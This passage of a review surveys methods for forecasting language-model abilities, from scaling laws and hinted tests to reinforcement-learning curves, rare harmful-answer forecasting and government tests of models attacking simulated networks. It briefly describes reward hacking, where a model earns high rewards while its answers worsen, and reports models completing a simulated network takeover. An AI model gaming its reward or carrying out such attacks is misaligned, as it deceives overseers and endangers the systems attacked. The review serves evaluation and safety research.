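Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and used them to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. The paper's abstract highlights this error of 0.05%, which was the smallest of four. The other three predictions, for models trained on a different text mixture, were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the measured rate.

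These are short extrapolations. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the fit and used about 2.5 times the compute. It also did poorly on the tasks, solving 6% of the programming problems at best and under 0.4% on the two other tests. Tiny success rates can evidently grow in an orderly way, but the experiment stops well before the point where a model becomes useful, so it doesn't show whether the same trend continues that far.

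PassUntil also doesn't work on tests where models can guess the right answer. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hide a real success rate of one in 10,000. Even on a test that asked models to name films from emojis, Hu and colleagues had to remove 9 of 50 questions, because models can produce titles that are common words by chance.

The straight line also failed on some of the eight tasks in which Hu and colleagues had models pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five of them, success rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted. They call this *accelerated emergence* and say it remains hard to predict. Under their assumptions, multi-step reasoning can't explain it, because the hardest step would limit the overall success rate and bend the line the other way.

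They suggest that a model may contain several circuits for a task and succeed if any one of them does. Suppose a circuit succeeds with probability p, where −ln p is 8·N^−0.1 for one circuit and 20·N^−0.4 for another, and N is the model's size relative to the smallest model. Up to N = 10, the first circuit is better, and its success rate reaches only 0.17%. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend would expect 1.8% at N = 1,000, but the second circuit would succeed 28% of the time at that size.

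After making their predictions, Hu and colleagues fitted a two-circuit curve to the five tasks. It matched better than the straight line, as a curve with more adjustable numbers usually will. They call their check of the circuit competition hypothesis superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models. This is the closest that forecasting work of this kind comes to studying circuit competition, and the hypothesis played no part in the successful predictions.

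### Predicting success over many attempts

Repeated sampling is expensive. A success rate of one in 100,000 takes 100,000 attempts on average to produce a single success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of attempts needed for a related forecast. They predict how often a model will solve a problem at least once in k attempts, a measure called *pass@k*. For a problem with success rate p,

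pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

A model's average success rate isn't enough to predict what share of problems it will solve within a given number of attempts at each. If it has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it will solve about 63% of them within 100 attempts. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 1%, but it will solve only 1% of the problems however many times it tries. Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates vary between problems. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also give hard problems more attempts by always choosing the problem with the fewest successes so far.

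The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and can predict scores above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues compared prediction methods, including their own, on programming, mathematics and attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. They treated the results from 10,000 recorded samples per problem as the true values. With a budget of 10,000 samples for a whole test, their method's predictions were closest to those values. They couldn't easily tell how much the choice of problems contributed on these datasets, though it clearly helped in some simulations.

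Kazdan and colleagues forecast how the same model will do with more attempts, which doesn't by itself predict how a larger model will do. Their method could reduce the compute needed for measurements like Hu and colleagues', but the distribution they fit assumes that every problem has some chance of success. Their data can't resolve success rates below one in 10,000, so it can't be used to distinguish a model that can't solve a problem at all from one that would need a million attempts.

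### Giving part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turn a test into a series of easier tests by giving hints. The hint level H is zero for the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution. H is the share shown.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with some words hidden. H is the share left visible.
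- *Logit mixing* runs a stronger model, the teacher, alongside the one under test. At each token, it adds H times the teacher's logits to the tested model's own.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions, so that models couldn't simply copy it.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without help. It also rose with scale at each hint level, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

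accuracy = σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute or model size and the β's are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

In an example with invented numbers, β₁ is 2, β₂ is 6, and the sum in brackets is −6 for a small model without hints, which gives an accuracy of 0.2%. Giving the model half the solution raises the sum to −3 and the accuracy to 5%, which is high enough to measure. Reaching 5% without hints would take 32 times the compute. The forecaster can estimate β₁ by comparing small models at the same hint level, then set H to zero and predict an accuracy of 12% for a model with 100 times the compute.

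The best test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe on between 3·10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The largest model solved 25.9% of a sample of GSM8K problems, while every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved 2% or less. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

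These forecasts extend over a 1,000-fold increase in compute, far more than Snell and colleagues or Hu and colleagues managed, but they depended on repeated training runs. They used averages over three random seeds for every compute budget except the largest, and their mean error across nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points. With one seed per budget, the mean error was 10.2 points. Snell and colleagues had one run of the 3-billion-parameter model, so luck in that run may have affected their forecasts as well.

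Across five model families and three tests, forecasts from hints had a median error of 4.3 points, against 21 for the ordinary curve. This comparison overstates the advantage of using hints, because two-parameter curves fitted to scores near zero can extrapolate to almost any score. For one family, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% when the true score was 12%, an error of about 88 points, whereas a forecast of zero would have been off by 12.

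Some ways of making a test easier are useless for forecasting. If models are given the correct answers to a random half of the questions, every model that scored zero now scores 50%, so the new scores don't show which model is closer to success. A useful hint has to separate models that look equally bad without it. Extra attempts do this to some extent. When van Adrichem and colleagues treated pass@k as a kind of hint, it generally improved on the ordinary curve but did worse than the average of the truncation and masking forecasts.

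Hints require worked solutions, which may be scarce for an ability that no model has. For the harder mathematics and general-knowledge tests, van Adrichem and colleagues got the solutions from leading models that could already solve the problems. The teacher in the Delphi experiment was a modest model, but it had the solution in its prompt and used a compatible vocabulary. For a new ability, people would have to write the solutions, which the researchers expect to become harder as models improve.

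### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Source of extra signal | Longest tested reach | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training on the task | About 4 times the compute | Training examples and a loss forecast |
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | Thousands of attempts | About 2.5 times | Answers that a program can check and guessing rarely hits |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Part of a solution, or a teacher | 1,000 times | Worked solutions, and several seeds for the best results |

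We can't directly compare how far ahead the three methods forecast, because Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which a score starts to rise, while the other two groups forecast a particular model's score. PassUntil is the easiest to apply to a new programming task with automatic tests because it needs no worked solutions. Unlike PassUntil, finetuning also works on multiple-choice questions.

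None of these methods measures memorising or generalising circuits, or requires knowing which is dominant. Snell and colleagues' main finding would fit Varma and colleagues' theory, in which more examples of a task favour the circuit that computes the rule. But it would fit equally well with the simpler explanation that more training on a task improves performance, and Snell and colleagues' formula works the same under both explanations.

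All three methods assume that the available models already have the ability in some weak form or can gain it with a little training. This assumption is false if every available model is below the minimum capacity for the task, as Zhao and colleagues' one-layer counting networks were. Models that still fail with help aren't necessarily below that minimum, because the help may have been too weak.

Researchers have studied false alarms less than accuracy. Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts only on tests where larger models already scored above chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any combination of family and test in which every model scored zero, because they considered prediction there trivial. But a method that relies on hints could wrongly predict a rise in those cases. How often this happens matters to a developer deciding whether to act on a forecast.

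## Where smooth extrapolation holds and where it fails

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss more reliably than anything else about it. Average scores across many tests are the next most predictable, followed by scores on individual tests where small models already beat chance. Forecasts are least reliable for tests that every existing model still fails. Forecasts for training after pretraining are harder to rank, because researchers have tested them only slightly beyond the data they were based on.

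### Pretraining loss

In practice, developers add a constant to the simple scaling law:

L(C) = a·C^−b + c

C is training compute, and c is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly. A developer trains several small models with the same recipe, fits a, b and c to their losses, and checks the curve against a larger model left out of the fit.

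OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of smooth extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

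Extrapolating that far requires a good estimate of the irreducible loss, but small models provide little information about it. The table compares two curves with invented constants, with the smallest model's compute set to 1.

| Compute | 1.5 + 1.5·C^−0.1 | 1.0 + 2.0·C^−0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.76 |

A forecaster who only had models trained with up to 100 units of compute could hardly choose between these curves. At 10,000 times that compute, the curves differ by 0.12, a large gap by the standards of the LLaMA 2 family.

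Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They made several fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million weights. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. This also affected a comparison of two transformer designs. The design that did worse in their tests seemed likely to overtake the other at larger sizes when the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each, but it never caught up when they assumed a shared value.

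Poor tuning can ruin the fit. Every training run needs settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, and small models are especially sensitive to them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-weight model within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-weight model. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If the small models are worse tuned than the large ones, the curve looks too steep and the forecast is too optimistic.

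The researchers couldn't detect a scaling law with only four settings per model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one, which they tested on a model about eight times as large as any in the fit.

### Averages over many tests

Averages over many tests say more about a model's skills than pretraining loss does, and they still change fairly regularly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

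score = σ(α·(C − D))

σ is the S-shaped function from van Adrichem and colleagues' formula, C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit uses only scores, not dates or compute. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

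Ho and colleagues set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and gave that test a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The table shows the scores the formula implies for WinoGrande and for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4.

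| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| A year of progress after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 96% | 69% |

A steady rise in capability can produce a jump on one test and almost no change on another. The last year of progress adds 49 points on the hard benchmark and 3 on WinoGrande.

To test their forecasts, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024 and compared it with actual progress over the following year. The trend slightly underestimated progress, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers deliberately chose this date as a hard case, but it is only one test covering one year.

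They also looked for a way to detect accelerations. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. When the simulated rate didn't change, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, which is just below their threshold of 2.

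Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers work, publishes an updated version of the scale in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch puts progress since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167.

These figures allow a rough check of the 2025 trend. Based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, one unit of the original scale is about 23 index points, so 0.69 units a year is about 16 points. At that rate, the best model in September 2026 should have scored about 167, which is what Astra scored. The overall rate of 0.55 units a year would have given about 164. The difference is small, and Epoch re-estimates the index as new results arrive, so this is modest evidence that the faster trend continued.

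Over part of the same period, scores on one benchmark rose abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a best score of 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March. By early September, the foundation had measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. At Epoch's rate, the index would have risen by only about 7 points in that time.

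Ho and colleagues' formula can reconcile the two. It implies that ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, rises in proportion to capability. On ARC-AGI-3 this quantity rose from −5.3 to 0.5. If it had risen at a constant rate, the best score on 24 July would have been between 27% and 32%, depending on the exact date in March. On that day ARC Prize reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Three scores from different models are weak evidence, but they are consistent with steady progress on a steep benchmark.

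A forecaster in March couldn't have made this calculation, because no one can estimate the slope from a score of 0.5%. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero.

The score also depends on the harness. On the day ARC Prize reported 62.7%, it reported 99.9% for the same model on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. A forecast of the score would have had to specify the harness as well as the model.

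### Single tests

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability succeeded under favourable conditions. It used HumanEval, the programming problems on which Hu and colleagues also tested PassUntil, and assumed that

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^−k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The one group for which it published a graph was the third easiest, where models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted the result very accurately. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

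The formula works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore forecast how an existing ability would grow, which doesn't show that it could have predicted a new one.

The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the test score. A model that solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10% has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both on 30%. The first model's average pass rate is 50%, though, while the second's is 30%.

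OpenAI also described a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell as models grew but rose with GPT-4, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, investigated how common such irregular trends are. They reviewed 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes, and looked for the relationship

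score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x is the model's loss on a fixed set of documents. This becomes a straight line when plotted against e^(c·x), so it is easy to extrapolate. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend at all.

The 39% applies only to these tasks and models, not to AI abilities in general. A trend may also be missing because the models are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend in a second group of models, whose losses covered a narrow range. There was a trend in Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider range.

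Small differences in set-up can also change the shape of a curve. On CommonsenseQA, the performance of Gadre and colleagues' models rose and fell with scale, whereas the second group's models improved smoothly. The two groups used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the trend.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

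*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a cause of irregular trends that applies to any multiple-choice test. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a question, including many that aren't among the options. The score depends on how the probability of the correct option compares with those of the wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the wrong options' probabilities as well.

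The table gives an invented example with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Most likely wrong option | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other two | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Correct option's share among the four | 40% | 41% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option 100 times as much probability as the smaller model does, but gets the question wrong when the smaller model got it right. The larger model has learned which answers are plausible, which raised the probability of one wrong answer even more than that of the correct one.

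Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks to find which step in calculating a score makes performance harder to predict. At each step, they measured how closely the result for each question rose with training compute. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the four options added up to 1, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

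The Brier score is continuous, but it didn't restore the lost correlation. So the continuous score that Schaeffer and two colleagues proposed as a remedy in 2023 isn't enough when it still depends on the wrong options. This may also help explain why two of Wu and Lo's tests improved without a jump when they scored only the raw probability of the correct answer.

In principle, a forecaster could predict the probability a model gives each option on each question, then calculate the score from those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, so such forecasts may be possible. But at any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers didn't test whether forecasts of individual options would be accurate enough to use.

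### When equal loss means equal ability

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that this holds only if the models are trained on the same data, a finding it credits to Mayilvahanan and colleagues. In their tests, equal loss still meant equal ability when the models differed in size, design, training settings and even how they split text into tokens.

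Lourie, Cho and colleagues checked this with their two transformer designs on a few easy tests, and models of both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss. The researchers chose tests on which very small models already made progress, so the result provides little evidence about abilities that appear later. It is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that runs with nearly the same loss may differ in whether they acquire an ability.

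Changing the training data can break the connection between loss and task performance, depending on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. When they measured loss on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

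Two models can have the same loss on web pages even though one is better at code. A developer who keeps the data fixed can still use loss to choose between model designs without knowing which abilities will follow.

### Training after pretraining

Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining, so a forecast based on pretraining alone leaves them out. The model attempts problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

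Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Compute is in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run. The test was 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set.

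The largest experiment trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score up to 45,000.

Predicting the score after doubling the compute may be an easy test if the score is already close to its ceiling. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A, 5,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the score is 56.4% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 58.1% after 100,000, so a forecast of no change would be off by less than two points.

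Cases where one method overtakes another are more convincing. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score. A curve fitted to early training predicted that higher score. The researchers repeated their standard run three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by only about 2 percentage points.

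The fitted ceiling depends on the training method. In an earlier version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some other choices made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted before a collapse can't predict it. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the score on the held-back problems continued to rise.

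Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, extended the question to other subjects. They trained Qwen3, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and compared the forecasts with the actual results up to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for averages over several tests, but less so for programming and planning.

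They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b·ln(C/C₀)

Within the first 200 steps, the straight line and the S-shaped curve both fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the model trained on the mixture levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good fit to past results therefore didn't show which formula to trust, even for a forecast at only twice the compute.

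In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics often raised a model's first-try accuracy but lowered the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised first-try accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The researchers argue that training may only make rare strategies more common. If so, sampling a model many times before reinforcement learning could show which abilities the training might strengthen.

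The evidence on new strategies is unclear. After training, 12.7% of the model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 responses from the original model to the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time, so many of these strategies may not be new.

Training methods also change from year to year. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of published models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

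On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary, so the best score available for a given amount of compute was rising. Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that the earlier models already covered, so they tested whether the boundary held over time, not whether it extrapolated to larger models. Accounting for compute also improved the boundary less than one might expect. Across all six tests, the average error in the share of models below it was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

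### When to trust a forecast

Extrapolation is safest when the next model will use the same data and training recipe as the models used to fit the trend. Developers rarely keep either fixed for long. When they change the recipe, they can train a few small models with the new one and check whether the old curve still fits. This check wouldn't reveal a change that helps only large models.

Scores should also have risen clearly above chance at several model sizes. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between about 22% and 28%, so a rise from 25% to 27% isn't enough to show a trend.

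How far a trend can safely be extrapolated depends on what is being forecast. OpenAI's loss forecast covered a factor of 10,000 in compute, and its forecast for selected programming problems covered a factor of 1,000. For reinforcement learning, the tests covered factors of two or three. A developer can test a method's range by using only smaller models to forecast the scores of the largest existing ones. If a method can't predict the scores of today's best model from models trained with a hundredth of its compute, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for a model trained with 100 times more compute than today's best.

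Averaging many tests makes forecasts more accurate when the errors are unrelated. If each of 40 test scores has an independent error of 5 points, the error of their average is about 0.8 points. Errors that affect all the tests don't cancel, and a new training method such as the one behind reasoning models can raise many scores at once. Like pretraining loss, averages also hide changes in individual abilities. If a model's score on one of the 40 tests goes from 10% to 90% and the others don't change, the average rises by 2 points.

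## Dangerous abilities: what has been forecast and what arrived

Developers most need warning of abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. There seems to be no published case of anyone using circuit competition, or any other measurement of a model's training, to predict such an ability before a model had it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective and calls forecasting of safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped.

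The nearest case in that review concerns an unwanted behavior called *reward hacking*, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns high rewards while its answers get worse for users. Abahana and colleagues predicted future reward hacking from measurements taken during training, such as how varied the model's outputs were. Their method had a ROC-AUC of 0.82. This means that 82% of the time, it rates a case that leads to reward hacking as riskier than one that doesn't, where guessing would give 50%. The method could help a developer decide which runs to inspect, but it doesn't predict what a model will be able to do.

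The review also describes work by Biderman and colleagues on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular piece of text, such as someone's personal details. They argue that misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss means paying for a full-size model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run. For a dangerous ability, the difference is smaller, since a false alarm might stop the full-size run.

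### Rare harmful answers at large scale

Before releasing a model, a developer may test it on a few thousand prompts, but users will send it billions. A model that refused every harmful request in testing may still comply with one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures from small tests.

They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This can be above zero even for a prompt that the model refuses almost every time. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, their formula is

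−ln Q(n) = K·n^−c

The researchers fitted K and c to the ten most effective prompts in the small test. In an example with invented numbers, the best prompt in 100 works 0.005% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.09% of the time. −ln Q therefore falls from about 10 to about 7. If −ln Q keeps falling by 30% with every tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 100,000 will work about 3% of the time.

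For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and split them into small test sets and large simulated deployments. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

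Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These misses matter less than they seem to, because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

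In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those containing a key term. Their average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The formula has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues used for rare successes on programming problems, with the number of prompts in place of the number of weights. That makes the task much easier, because Jones and colleagues forecast how often a finished model will do something it can already do, while forecasting a new ability means predicting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but real attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests,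 far short of billions of prompts.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ability is a better test of whether people foresee new dangers, because public measurements of it cover several generations of models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks it using the *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

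METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit research organisation, calculates a model's time horizon on software tasks. METR times human experts on most of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against human time, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish faster than people.

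AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies this measure to tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend suggested.

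AISI says its curve isn't a prediction, so this wasn't a failed forecast. But a forecaster could easily have trusted the curve too much. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models was left out. The fit therefore didn't depend on a single model, but this didn't guarantee that the next models would follow it.

It is unclear how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

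METR had a similar problem measuring the model. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At 80% reliability, though, Mythos Preview was close to METR's trend. AISI calculated that including the model shortens the doubling time on METR's tasks only from 4.2 months to 4. Whether a model's progress looks sudden can therefore depend on the tasks used to measure it.

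Some people doubt that there was a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet the release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. This argument casts more doubt on the predicted harm than on the leap in ability, since two developers may have made the same gain at about the same time.

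AISI also built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", for models to attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) gives the results of ten attempts by each model. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

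| Attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all ten | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all ten | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, the seven unfinished | about 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Its average number of steps was 38% higher than Opus 4.6's. Some of the difference between these two gains comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as in exact arithmetic. But the average rose mainly because of the complete attacks. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6 had.

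Ten attempts are also too few to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could be chance, but its results on the second network also suggest that it improved. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release.

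The step count gave some warning, since Opus 4.6's average of 16 showed that models could already carry out half of the attack. But it couldn't show whether the next model would finish or get stuck at the same place. Neither of AISI's reports mentions an earlier forecast of a complete attack.

The ability that arrived was also limited. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview already had access to a network that nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore describes the model as able to attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

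### What forecasters expected

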